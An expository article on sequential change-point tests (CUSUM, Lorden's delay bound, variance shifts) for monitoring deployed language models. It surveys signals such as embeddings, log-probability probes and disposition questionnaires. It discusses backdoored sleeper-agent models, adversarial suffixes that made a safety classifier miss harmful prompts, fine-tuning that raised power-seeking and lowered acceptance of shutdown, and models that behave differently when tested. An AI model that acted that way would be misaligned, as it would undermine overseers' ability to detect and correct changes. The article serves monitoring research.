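# Sequential change-point tests for shifts in mean and variance in high-dimensional monitoring streams from deployed AI systems

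## What a monitoring stream is and what a sequential test promises

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time from a process that may change at an unknown moment. It aims to detect the change soon after it happens while rarely raising false alarms. The subject grew out of factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts, from the 1920s and 1930s, plotted each measurement and signalled a fault when one fell outside preset limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up evidence across measurements, which detects small changes sooner. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists later uses, including monitoring machines and detecting network intrusions and the onset of epidemics.

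Deployed AI systems are a newer candidate for sequential testing. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that after release the mix of prompts shifts, the documents a model retrieves change and its developer updates it, so a good evaluation before release does not establish how the system will behave months later. The operator then needs to know whether the system's behaviour has changed, which is a different question from whether any one answer is good.

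### One embedding per response

Suppose a company runs a language model that answers customers' questions. After each response, a much smaller model turns the text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses one such model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces 384 numbers per response in about 8 milliseconds. The first response yields a vector $x_1$, the second $x_2$, and so on. This time-ordered sequence of vectors is the *stream*, and each of the 384 positions in a vector is a *coordinate*.

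The *distribution* of the stream gives the probability that the next response will land in any given region of this 384-dimensional space. Nobody can write it down exactly for real text, since it depends on who is asking, what they ask and how the model answers. But an operator can estimate summaries of it from a *reference sample*, data collected while the system is, as far as anyone knows, behaving normally. The *mean* is the average vector. The *variance* of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its own mean, and the sum of all 384 variances, the total variance, measures how widely the responses scatter around the mean vector. The *covariance* of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is a 384 × 384 table containing the 384 variances and 73,536 distinct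 covariances. Here, "spread" refers to both variances and covariances.

If the model starts answering every question more formally, the centre of the cloud moves. If an update makes half the answers curter and the other half more effusive, the centre may stay put while the cloud widens.

The sleeper-agent work tries to detect models with a hidden backdoor, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. It averages the embeddings of safe responses, computes one minus the cosine similarity between each new response's embedding and that average, and flags the response if the result is too many standard deviations above normal. This is structurally a Shewhart chart, because it judges each response separately. It will flag a single response far from the average, but it may miss a slight shift in all responses, however long the shift lasts, because it doesn't accumulate evidence across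 responses. The cut-off is chosen to maximise the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on labelled examples, which doesn't fix the rate of false alarms over weeks of operation.

### Alarms, false alarms and delay

The *change point*, written $\nu$, is the unknown time at which the distribution of the stream changes. In the simplest model, observations up to and including $x_\nu$ are drawn independently from a probability density $p_0$, and later ones from another density $p_1$. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) also defines $\nu$ as the last observation before the change. Many publications define it as the first observation after the change, so delays quoted in different publications can differ by one.

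An alarm is a *stopping time*, meaning that the decision to stop at observation $t$ may depend on $x_1, \dots, x_t$ but not on later observations. The rule "stop at the first response more than three standard deviations from the centre" meets this condition, but "stop at the most unusual response of the day" does not, because nobody can identify that response until the day is over.

The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. For a service that produces 10,000 responses a day, an ARL of 10,000 means roughly one false alarm a day, and limiting false alarms to about one a month requires an ARL near 300,000. Since the ARL is an average, some false alarms will come much earlier.

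The *detection delay* is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. Its expected value depends on when the change comes and on what the stream looked like beforehand, and no procedure minimises it for every change point at once. Theorists therefore use the worst case. Gary Lorden's 1971 criterion is the maximum expected delay over all change points and all possible histories before the change; a later one by Moshe Pollak takes the maximum over change points only. Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's criterion somewhat pessimistic, but they also report an interpretation by George Moustakides that makes it look more reasonable. Lorden's criterion gives the expected delay when an adversary watches the stream and picks the worst moment for the change, while Pollak's assumes an adversary who knows how the test performs but cannot see the data. The appropriate criterion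 for an AI monitor depends on whether anyone who might tamper with the system can also read its measurements.

A *retrospective* test, by contrast, searches a finished dataset once. An analyst with last month's 300,000 responses can look for a change anywhere among them and accept, say, a 5% chance of finding one that is not there. A monitor has to decide again at every observation, indefinitely, and a 5% test repeated on each fresh, independent batch will produce a false alarm every twenty batches on average.

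*Adaptive Change Point Monitoring for High-Dimensional Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two traditions of sequential monitoring that handle repeated testing differently. One, from Page and Lorden, constrains the average run length (ARL). The other starts from a stretch of training data and bounds the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Wu and colleagues find the two hard to compare because they use different assumptions and performance measures. A cumulative-sum monitor with an ARL of 10,000 will more often than not raise a false alarm within its first 10,000 observations, whereas a monitor of the second kind might hold that chance to 5%.

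### Page's cumulative sum

Page's procedure, the *CUSUM*, rests on one quantity, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation:

$$\ell_t = \ln \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}.$$

The log-likelihood ratio $\ell_t$ is positive when $x_t$ is more probable under the changed distribution than under the original, and negative when it is less probable. Its average is below zero before the change and above zero afterward, so a running total of the $\ell_t$ drifts down until the change point and then climbs.

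If someone knew that the change had come just before observation $k$, the evidence for it at time $t$ would be the ratio of two joint densities, one with the switch at $k$ and one with no switch. Everything before $k$ cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is $\ell_k + \dots + \ell_t$. Since $k$ is unknown, take the starting point that makes this sum largest, and allow the empty sum, zero, for the case where no start looks good. Call the result $S_t$. The best start at time $t$ is either the best start at time $t-1$ with one more term added, or no start at all. Hence

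$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm the first time $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The monitor has to store a single number between observations. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 textbook on abrupt changes, also gives Page's own reading of the recursion: run a sequential test of "changed" against "unchanged", and each time the total falls to zero, accept "unchanged" and start the test afresh.

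Suppose one coordinate is normally distributed, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change to detect is a rise in the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for each observation is then $x_t - \tfrac12$, so an observation is evidence for the change if it is above one half and evidence against it if it is below.

| Observation | $x_t$ | $x_t - \tfrac12$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
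| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

With $h = 2.5$, the alarm comes at the sixth observation. The largest observation is 1.6, so a Shewhart chart with its limit at three standard deviations would have raised no alarm. $S_t$ was last zero after the second observation, which is the procedure's estimate of the change point.

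While nothing has changed, a CUSUM with threshold $h$ takes at least $e^h$ observations on average to raise a false alarm. To see why, suppose we place a new one-unit bet on "the change starts here" before every observation, and multiply every open bet by the likelihood ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ as each observation arrives. Before a change, this ratio has an expected value of exactly 1, because averaging it over $p_0$ adds up all of $p_1$. The bets therefore neither gain nor lose on average, so at any stopping time their expected total value equals the expected number of observations so far. When the CUSUM raises an alarm, at least one bet has grown to $e^h$ or more, so the expected total, and therefore the expected number of observations, is at least $e^h$.

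For $h = 2.5$, that bound guarantees an ARL of only about 12, which is enough for an exercise but too low to be useful in deployment. Guaranteeing an ARL of 10,000 requires $h = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. The true ARL at a given threshold is higher than the guaranteed value, and a later section covers how to calibrate the threshold more closely.

The worst-case delay is also easy to find. Since $S_t$ never goes below zero, the worst history is one that leaves it at zero when the change arrives, which is equivalent to starting the test afresh. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the Lorden and Pollak delays are equal for the CUSUM for this reason, so anyone can estimate both by simulating streams that are in the changed state from the first observation.

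### Evidence per observation, and Lorden's bound

How fast $S_t$ climbs after the change depends on how different the two densities are. The right measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-likelihood ratio under the new distribution:

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_1}\!\left[\ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average evidence for the change that one post-change observation provides. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and each nat of evidence multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e$, about 2.7. For a normal variable whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so the change in the table provides an average of half a nat per observation.

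For vectors, Malinas, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, give the formula for normal data with $p$ coordinates, rescaled so that before the change the mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix. If the mean becomes $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$,

$$D = \tfrac12\left(\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \ln\det\Sigma - p\right).$$

The first term comes from the change in mean, and the rest comes from the change in variance. If the variance of each of 384 independent coordinates rises by 10% and the means stay the same, the formula gives 0.9 nats per observation. That is more than the 0.5 nats from a one-standard-deviation rise in the mean of one coordinate. A test based only on the average cannot use the evidence from the change in variance.

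Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, connected this quantity to the two performance measures. Among all stopping times whose ARL is at least some large value, the worst-case expected delay cannot be much smaller than

$$\frac{\ln(\mathrm{ARL})}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}.$$

The CUSUM with $h = \ln(\mathrm{ARL})$ achieves this delay asymptotically, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the bound tends to 1 as the ARL grows. Intuitively, the total has to climb to $\ln(\mathrm{ARL})$ and gains $D$ per step. Proving that no other test can do better is harder. Moustakides later showed that a CUSUM whose threshold meets the required ARL exactly is optimal by Lorden's criterion at every ARL.

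For the shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of 10,000, the formula gives 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 observations. This is the leading term, and Veeravalli and Banerjee's sharper results include a constant correction that can move it by a few observations. Raising the ARL to a million makes false alarms a hundred times rarer but increases the delay only from 18 to 28 observations, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. The size of the change affects the delay far more. At an ARL of 10,000, a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 74 observations to detect. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which Veeravalli and Banerjee plot to show that it is invisible to the eye, carries 0.005 nats and takes more than 1,800.

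These results assume independent observations, but a language model's responses are not independent because, as Xie notes, conversations run over several turns, users adapt to earlier answers, and tool outputs feed into later prompts. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, recounts his 1998 proof that the CUSUM remains asymptotically optimal for dependent data under regularity conditions. Roughly, the log-likelihood ratio must accumulate at a steady rate after the change, and that rate replaces the divergence. But computing the ratio now requires the density of each observation given all earlier ones, which is unknown for streams of text embeddings.

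### What the CUSUM has to know

Even with independent data, the recursion needs $p_0$ and $p_1$. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it reasonable to assume $p_0$ is known when changes are rare and there is time to estimate it, which is the purpose of a reference sample. It is less reasonable to assume the post-change density $p_1$ is known, because an operator who needs a general monitor usually doesn't know in advance how the model will change.

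A wrong guess about the post-change parameters can leave a change effectively undetected, not just delay its detection. The monitor in the table is built for a rise of one standard deviation. If the mean falls by one instead, the average increment goes from −0.5 to −1.5 and $S_t$ stays near zero. If the standard deviation doubles around an unchanged mean, the average increment is still −0.5, so the total still drifts down and only its wider swings can carry it to the threshold. One remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio, which at every step fits the post-change parameters that make the recent data look most like a change. Another is to average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible parameters. For standard one-parameter families, both reach Lorden's rate to leading order without knowing the parameter. However, they lose the one-line recursion because they need the past observations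 themselves, or at least a *window*, a block of the most recent ones.

Fitting parameters from a window introduces the second difficulty, the number of coordinates. Malinas and colleagues study a CUSUM that estimates the post-change mean and covariance from the last $n$ observations and plugs them into the recursion. With 384 coordinates and a window of 200 responses, the estimated covariance matrix is singular, with zero variance in at least 185 directions. It therefore has no inverse, and the normal density used in the recursion does not exist. A window somewhat longer than 384 removes the singularity but leaves a large error, which does not vanish if the window grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates. In their analysis, the delay is inversely proportional to the divergence between the new and old distributions minus the divergence between the new distribution and its estimate.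 Estimation error therefore reduces the evidence from each observation, and for a small change it can cancel all of it. The classical theory would apply again with a window many times longer than 384, but the time needed to fill that window with post-change responses is part of the delay.

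## Choosing what to record from a deployed model

The 384 coordinates that make the covariance so hard to estimate come from the operator's choice of embedding model. A different record would pose a different estimation problem, and it would also change which shifts a test can detect. Suppose the operator reduces each interaction $X$ to a measurement $S = \phi(X)$. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality, this never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after a change:

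$$D(P_1^S \,\|\, P_0^S) \;\le\; D(P_1^X \,\|\, P_0^X).$$

Lorden's lower bound on the delay is inversely proportional to this divergence, so leaving evidence out of the record raises the bound for every test. No test on $S$ can detect a change that leaves the distribution of $S$ the same. But a summary with few coordinates lets the operator estimate normal behaviour from a modest reference sample. The aim is therefore a short record that keeps most of the evidence for the changes that matter.

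Xie describes the same step for language models. Each completed interaction is a triple $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$, where $P_t$ is the prompt with its context, $R_t$ is the response, and $U_t$ is any feedback from a user or tool. The monitored stream consists of scores, each computed from a triple and the history preceding it. The score might measure calibration, refusals or agreement with users' corrections, and Xie does not expect one score to suit every system.

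### Five signals

The candidate signals below differ mainly in the access to the model they require. *Hidden activations* are the numbers a model computes internally between prompt and response. A *token* is a word or part of a word, the unit of text a language model processes and generates. A token's *log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it.

| Signal | One observation | Access needed | What it can reveal | Main gap |
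|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | A vector per token, often averaged over a prompt or response | The model's weights | Internal changes that do not reach the text | Values have meaning only for one model |
| Embeddings | A vector per prompt or response | The text | Changes in topic, style and content | A wrong figure may barely move the vector |
| Classifier scores | A number or label per text | The text and a classifier | Changes in one named property | Every other property |
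| Token log-probabilities | One or more numbers per token | An interface that returns them | Very small changes in weights or serving software | No indication of what changed |
| Questionnaire answers | A scored reply, usually pooled over many questions | Permission to send prompts | Changes in named tendencies | Anything the questions omit |

An attack on a classifier can also make its scores unreliable. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to make one safety classifier score them as safe. A monitor of that classifier's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacked prompts mostly scored like ordinary ones. A second classifier, Llama Guard, gave the same prompts much higher danger scores than normal traffic, and a monitor of its scores raised an alarm in 14 of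 the 40 runs. Twenty-two prompts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a reason to record scores from two classifiers.

### What counts as one observation

An observation can be a token, a response, a conversation or a batch, and both the ARL and the detection delay are measured in observations. For the service with 10,000 responses a day, an ARL of 10,000 gave one false alarm a day because each response was an observation. The same ARL means a false alarm every 33 responses if the observations are tokens, at 300 tokens per response, and every 27 years if they are daily summaries.

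Recording smaller units allows faster detection in principle, but those units depend more on one another, which is why Xie proposes the whole interaction history as the unit of analysis. Conversations with different users are closer to independent, as the classical tests assume, though a news event can still affect many of them at once.

Averaging responses in large batches preserves the evidence of a shift in their mean but discards nearly all the evidence of a change in their variance. If the mean of $n$ independent, normally distributed measurements shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, together they provide $n\delta^2/2$ nats of evidence. Their average has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the same shift is $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$ of its standard deviations, and the average alone also provides $n\delta^2/2$ nats. If instead the variance is multiplied by $r$, each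 measurement provides $\tfrac12(r - \ln r - 1)$ nats. The variance of the average is also multiplied by $r$, so the average provides only as much evidence as one measurement. A batch of 100 recorded as a single average therefore keeps 1% of the evidence about variance. Batch records should include the variance within each batch as well as its average.

### Live traffic or fixed prompts

The main design choice is whether to measure responses to real users or responses to a fixed set of prompts sent repeatedly. In live traffic, the probability of an interaction is the probability that someone sends the prompt times the probability that the model gives that response. A test on the responses therefore cannot distinguish a change in what users send from a change in how the model responds.

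Suppose half of a company's users ask about billing and half about technical faults. On one coordinate, responses about billing have mean −1, responses about faults have mean +1, and each group has variance 0.25. Across all responses, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.25. If a billing error then leads 90% of users to ask about billing, the mean becomes −0.8 and the variance 0.61, even though the model answers every question as before. Recording the topic of each prompt would allow comparisons within topics, but only for the topics someone thought to separate.

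Sending the same prompts repeatedly prevents changes in what users ask from causing shifts in the recorded data. This matters most to people who rent a model from someone else. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in their compliance documents may not be the one the provider now serves. But fixed prompts reveal only changes in the behaviour they test. They miss a backdoor whose trigger they do not contain, a corrupted document that only customers' questions retrieve, and a fault on servers that the test requests never reach. A provider could also recognise the prompts and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model.

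*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing risk in language-model systems, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of prompts and a fresh set reflecting changed conditions. It also proposes measuring the probability that consecutive versions produce different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. This measure would detect a rise in refusals, but not a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

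### Probes of a single token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use about the smallest fixed prompt possible, the letter "x", and ask for one token in reply. Some providers return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with it. These values fluctuate between identical requests, because a server processes requests in batches whose make-up affects the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different hardware. The method therefore compares two groups of requests, averages each token's log-probability within each group, and computes

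$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. To judge whether $S$ is large, the method shuffles the requests between the groups many times and recomputes it.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, with 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made each version by fine-tuning the model on between 1 and 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

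| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The one-token method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. This is plausible even with a prompt as uninformative as "x", because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all of a model's weights. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and changes the model far less.

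An AUC describes a single comparison, but monitoring repeats the comparison, and hourly checks with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. For live monitoring the team used a much stricter rule, under which $S$ had to exceed 1.0 and also be more than 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months and 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider), this rule flagged 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. The statistic compares only averages, so the test would have no power to detect a change if a provider moved a model to hardware that made the log-probabilities fluctuate twice as much around the same averages.

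Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a probe that needs only the output token. At temperature zero, a model always picks its likeliest token, so for most prompts it returns the same token every time, even after a slight change to the weights. The probe instead uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the likeliest. Rounding and hardware noise break the tie differently from one request to the next, but a slight change to the weights usually makes one of the two tokens likelier. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change goes to zero for a prompt with one top token and, for almost every kind of small change, to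 infinity for a prompt with a tie.

To find these prompts, the method sends random, very short prompts three times each and keeps those that return more than one answer. It sends each chosen prompt 50 times to build a reference sample, then sends five prompts three times each at every later check. On an extended version of TinyChange, this gave an AUC of 0.9 for \$2.20 a year, and an AUC of 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The best rival that used only output tokens reached 0.88 and cost \$67 a year. The search found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes, one of which matches a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. When an output that was split evenly between two tokens settles on one, the first token's share moves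 from ½ to 0 or 1 and the variance falls from ¼ to 0. The mean of a two-valued record determines its variance, so the variance does not need a separate test here.

Richer probes can detect more kinds of change but need more requests. The Stability Monitor of Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends 800 short requests at each check, embeds the responses and compares their whole distribution with a baseline. It detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next hourly check. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. Lowering the temperature mostly makes responses less varied, so this was the test closest to a pure change in spread. Detection may have been slow for that reason or because the change was small, and one case is not enough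 to tell which.

### A questionnaire, with reasoning on and off

One-token probes detect that something changed, but an operator may need to know whether the model has become more willing to help with crimes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures such tendencies directly. One set of 30 questions asks whether the model would decline chances to expand its resources or access, and another set of 30 asks whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six paraphrases. A third set consists of 35 harmful requests. A separate language model labels every reply, and the reading is the percentage labeled aligned.

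Kaplan treats each question, rather than each paraphrase, as the independent unit because replies to paraphrases of the same question resemble each other. This dependence up to tripled the variance of some comparisons. Running the full set of questions twice on an unchanged model gave differences consistent with chance. On self-interest, the instrument could reliably detect drifts of about 3 percentage points in a model that started near 95% aligned, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that started lower.

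Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in the model's self-interest reading, in percentage points, compared with a version fine-tuned only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
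|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, a monitor would have detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. In a separate run with 75% harmful answers, even 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before it finished, reduced the drift from 20.9 points to 4.7. The written reasoning was about as aligned as the answers, so the model was not stating bad intentions in its reasoning and then concealing them in its answers. It is still unclear why reasoning has this effect. The record should therefore include the reasoning setting, and the questionnaire should be run with reasoning both on and off.

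Pooling can also hide a shift. In a preliminary run, the aligned rate across seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the rate for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. A stream with one coordinate per tendency would have shown that larger drop. The experiments cover two small models that were deliberately fine-tuned, and they compare models before and after the change without running a sequential test. The readings also depend on the labelling model staying the same, which a later section discusses. Two other models rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, so the questionnaire could miss a shift in a model that behaves differently when tested.

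### Live traffic that nobody may read

Fixed prompts give no information about users, and privacy rules often stop an operator from reading what users write. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft runs on a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside the protected environment, a language model and some simple measurements are used to label each interaction in 21 categories, such as intent, tone, subject and length, and only these labels leave the environment. The system counts the labels daily, so each observation is a table of one day's counts.

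For each category, ProxyDrift computes the distance $d$ between the distribution of labels in production and in an offline test set, and compares it with the average distance after random shuffles of the test set's proportions:

$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{shuffled}}]}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they are no closer than chance. The overall alignment is a weighted average over categories. Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of traffic in April 2026, while a synthetic set drawn to match the traffic scored 0.917. The assistant's accuracy was rated 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic set, which suggests that the hand-made set had made the assistant look more accurate than it was.

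These labels mostly describe requests, so a drop in alignment points to a change in users rather than in the model. The score also depends almost entirely on each category taken separately. A second synthetic set, in which every label was drawn independently to remove all relationships between categories, still scored 0.897. If users began combining familiar intents and subjects in new ways, the score would hardly change. Such a shift is the categorical version of a change in covariance with no change in the means. ProxyDrift stores counts for pairs of categories, so a test could use them. Levit and colleagues report no alarm rule with a stated false-alarm rate.

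Harmless variety in traffic can set off a live monitor too. Leong calibrated a monitor of safety-classifier scores on one source of benign prompts, then ran it on a benign mixture that included code, creative writing and multi-turn chat. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The reference sample therefore has to include the kinds of traffic the monitor will receive.

### A signal that cannot register the failure

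Some records leave out exactly the evidence the operator needs. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, analyse a tempting way to follow a single response token by token. The monitor takes the log-probability of each token $w_t$ and subtracts the value the model itself would expect on average:

$$D_t = \ln p(w_t) + H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w).$$

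The entropy $H_t$ is minus the expected log-probability, so $D_t$ has mean zero for any distribution $p$, provided the model samples from $p$. This holds for a healthy model, a faulty one and a replacement model. When a model gets stuck repeating a phrase with $p(w_t)$ close to 1, the log-probability and the entropy are both close to zero, and so is $D_t$.

The team tested this on constructed token streams, 100 for each of four conditions, rather than on text from a real model. A running total of $D_t$ raised false alarms on 63% of the healthy streams and caught 42% of the confident loops. Their replacement applies a CUSUM to a score that combines uncertainty with a direct measure of repeated phrases. It caught every constructed loop and raised no alarms on the healthy streams, as expected, because the loops consisted of the verbatim repetition that the score measures. The team also ran a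 pilot on real responses to 100 school mathematics problems. The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, rarely looped. Its compressed version most often failed by not finishing, with 49% of its wrong answers reaching the length limit, compared with 6% of its right ones. The calibrated detector's false-alarm rate was about 20%, against a target of 5%.

Log-probability tracking succeeds despite this because it compares log-probabilities with values recorded earlier, whereas $D_t$ subtracts an expectation that changes along with the model. During a loop, the mean of $D_t$ stays at zero but its variance collapses. A test for a change in variance could detect this, although a stretch of correct and highly predictable text would cause a similar drop.

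### Text first, or activations?

Xie holds that monitoring should start from observable interaction histories, with internal representations as an optional refinement. Outsiders can audit a history of prompts and responses, whereas activations are specific to one model and often inaccessible. Activations are also less practical to monitor because their coordinates change meaning when a new model replaces the old one, so the operator has to collect a new reference sample.

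The reason to record activations is that a model can change while the text stays the same. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which presents a text-only monitor, acknowledges that an innocuous-looking prompt designed to elicit flattery may shift a model's activations without alerting such a monitor. Reading activations requires the model's weights and usually a set of contrasting prompts, which are used to find the direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait.

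Kaplan measured what this access adds in the fine-tuned Qwen models. The activation reading for power-seeking reached 20% of its full shift when a quarter of the training answers were harmful and 71% when three-quarters were, while the models' answers with reasoning on had not changed. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then added, without making the model's self-interest answers any less aligned. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes more generally that instruments can detect a changed distribution without determining whether the change is harmful.

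Xie's order is therefore sound for deciding what an alarm should mean, but an operator who has the weights and serves a reasoning model loses early warning by recording only text. An outside evaluator can recover much of that warning by switching reasoning off, if the provider allows it. At three-quarters harmful, the drift in Qwen's answers without reasoning was also 71% of its full size.

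## Why a change in spread needs its own test

The simplest monitor for any of these records watches its average. The one-coordinate CUSUM kept drifting down when only the standard deviation changed, and the same happens with any number of coordinates. If the covariance before the change is $\Sigma_0$ and the monitor expects the mean to move from zero to $\mu$, each observation adds

$$\ell_t = \mu^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} x_t - \tfrac12\, \mu^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}\mu.$$

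This expression is linear in $x_t$, so its expected value depends only on the mean of $x_t$. While the mean stays at zero, the running total drifts down at the same rate regardless of the observations' variance.

An increase in variance alone can still set off an alarm by chance. Suppose a CUSUM is designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the mean, with its threshold set for an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 observations when nothing has changed. By David Siegmund's standard approximation for normal data, the expected wait for an alarm falls to about 28 observations if the variance quadruples. If the variance rises by only 10%, the wait is about 650, and nobody could tell such an alarm from a false one. If the variance halves, the wait grows to about 130,000, so the monitor will rarely raise an alarm even though the stream has changed.

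### The evidence in a change of variance

Suppose one normal coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the change multiplies its variance by $r$. The log-likelihood ratio is then

$$\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac1r\right)x^2 - \tfrac12 \ln r.$$

It contains $x^2$ where the mean test has $x$, so an observation counts by its distance from the mean, on either side. Before the change $x^2$ averages 1, which makes the average increment negative for every $r$ other than 1. Afterwards $x^2$ averages $r$, and the average increment is $\tfrac12(r - 1 - \ln r)$, which is always positive. For independent coordinates these contributions add up, along with the $\tfrac12\delta^2$ from a mean shift of $\delta$ old standard deviations:

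$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\tfrac12\delta_j^2 + \tfrac12\left(r_j - 1 - \ln r_j\right)\right].$$

A 10% rise in the variance of a single coordinate provides only 0.0023 nats of evidence per observation. If the variance of all $d = 100$ coordinates rises by 10%, the total is 0.23 nats per observation, and Lorden's bound on detection delay at an ARL of 1,000 is $\ln 1000 / 0.23$, or about 30 observations. A mean shift that provides the same evidence would move every coordinate by only 0.07 standard deviations.

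This evidence appears in the squared length of the vector, which is the sum of its 100 squared coordinates. Before the change, the squared length averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. Afterwards it averages 110, a shift of 0.7 standard deviations. A single response provides little evidence of a shift this size, but a few dozen together provide a good deal.

The figure of 30 assumes that all 100 coordinates widen and that they are independent. If only 10 widen, the bound rises to about 295. If the coordinates are correlated, as embedding coordinates are, their squares tend to rise and fall together, so a plain sum of squares fluctuates more.

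### A few altered responses

Faults in deployed systems often affect only part of the traffic. Anthropic reported in its incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) that a bug had degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with the impact growing from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

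Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later case that was harder to see. Three changes to the company's coding tool in March and April 2026 each affected a different slice of traffic. One was a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The company at first found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It published no embeddings or scores from either period, so outsiders cannot check whether their spread increased.

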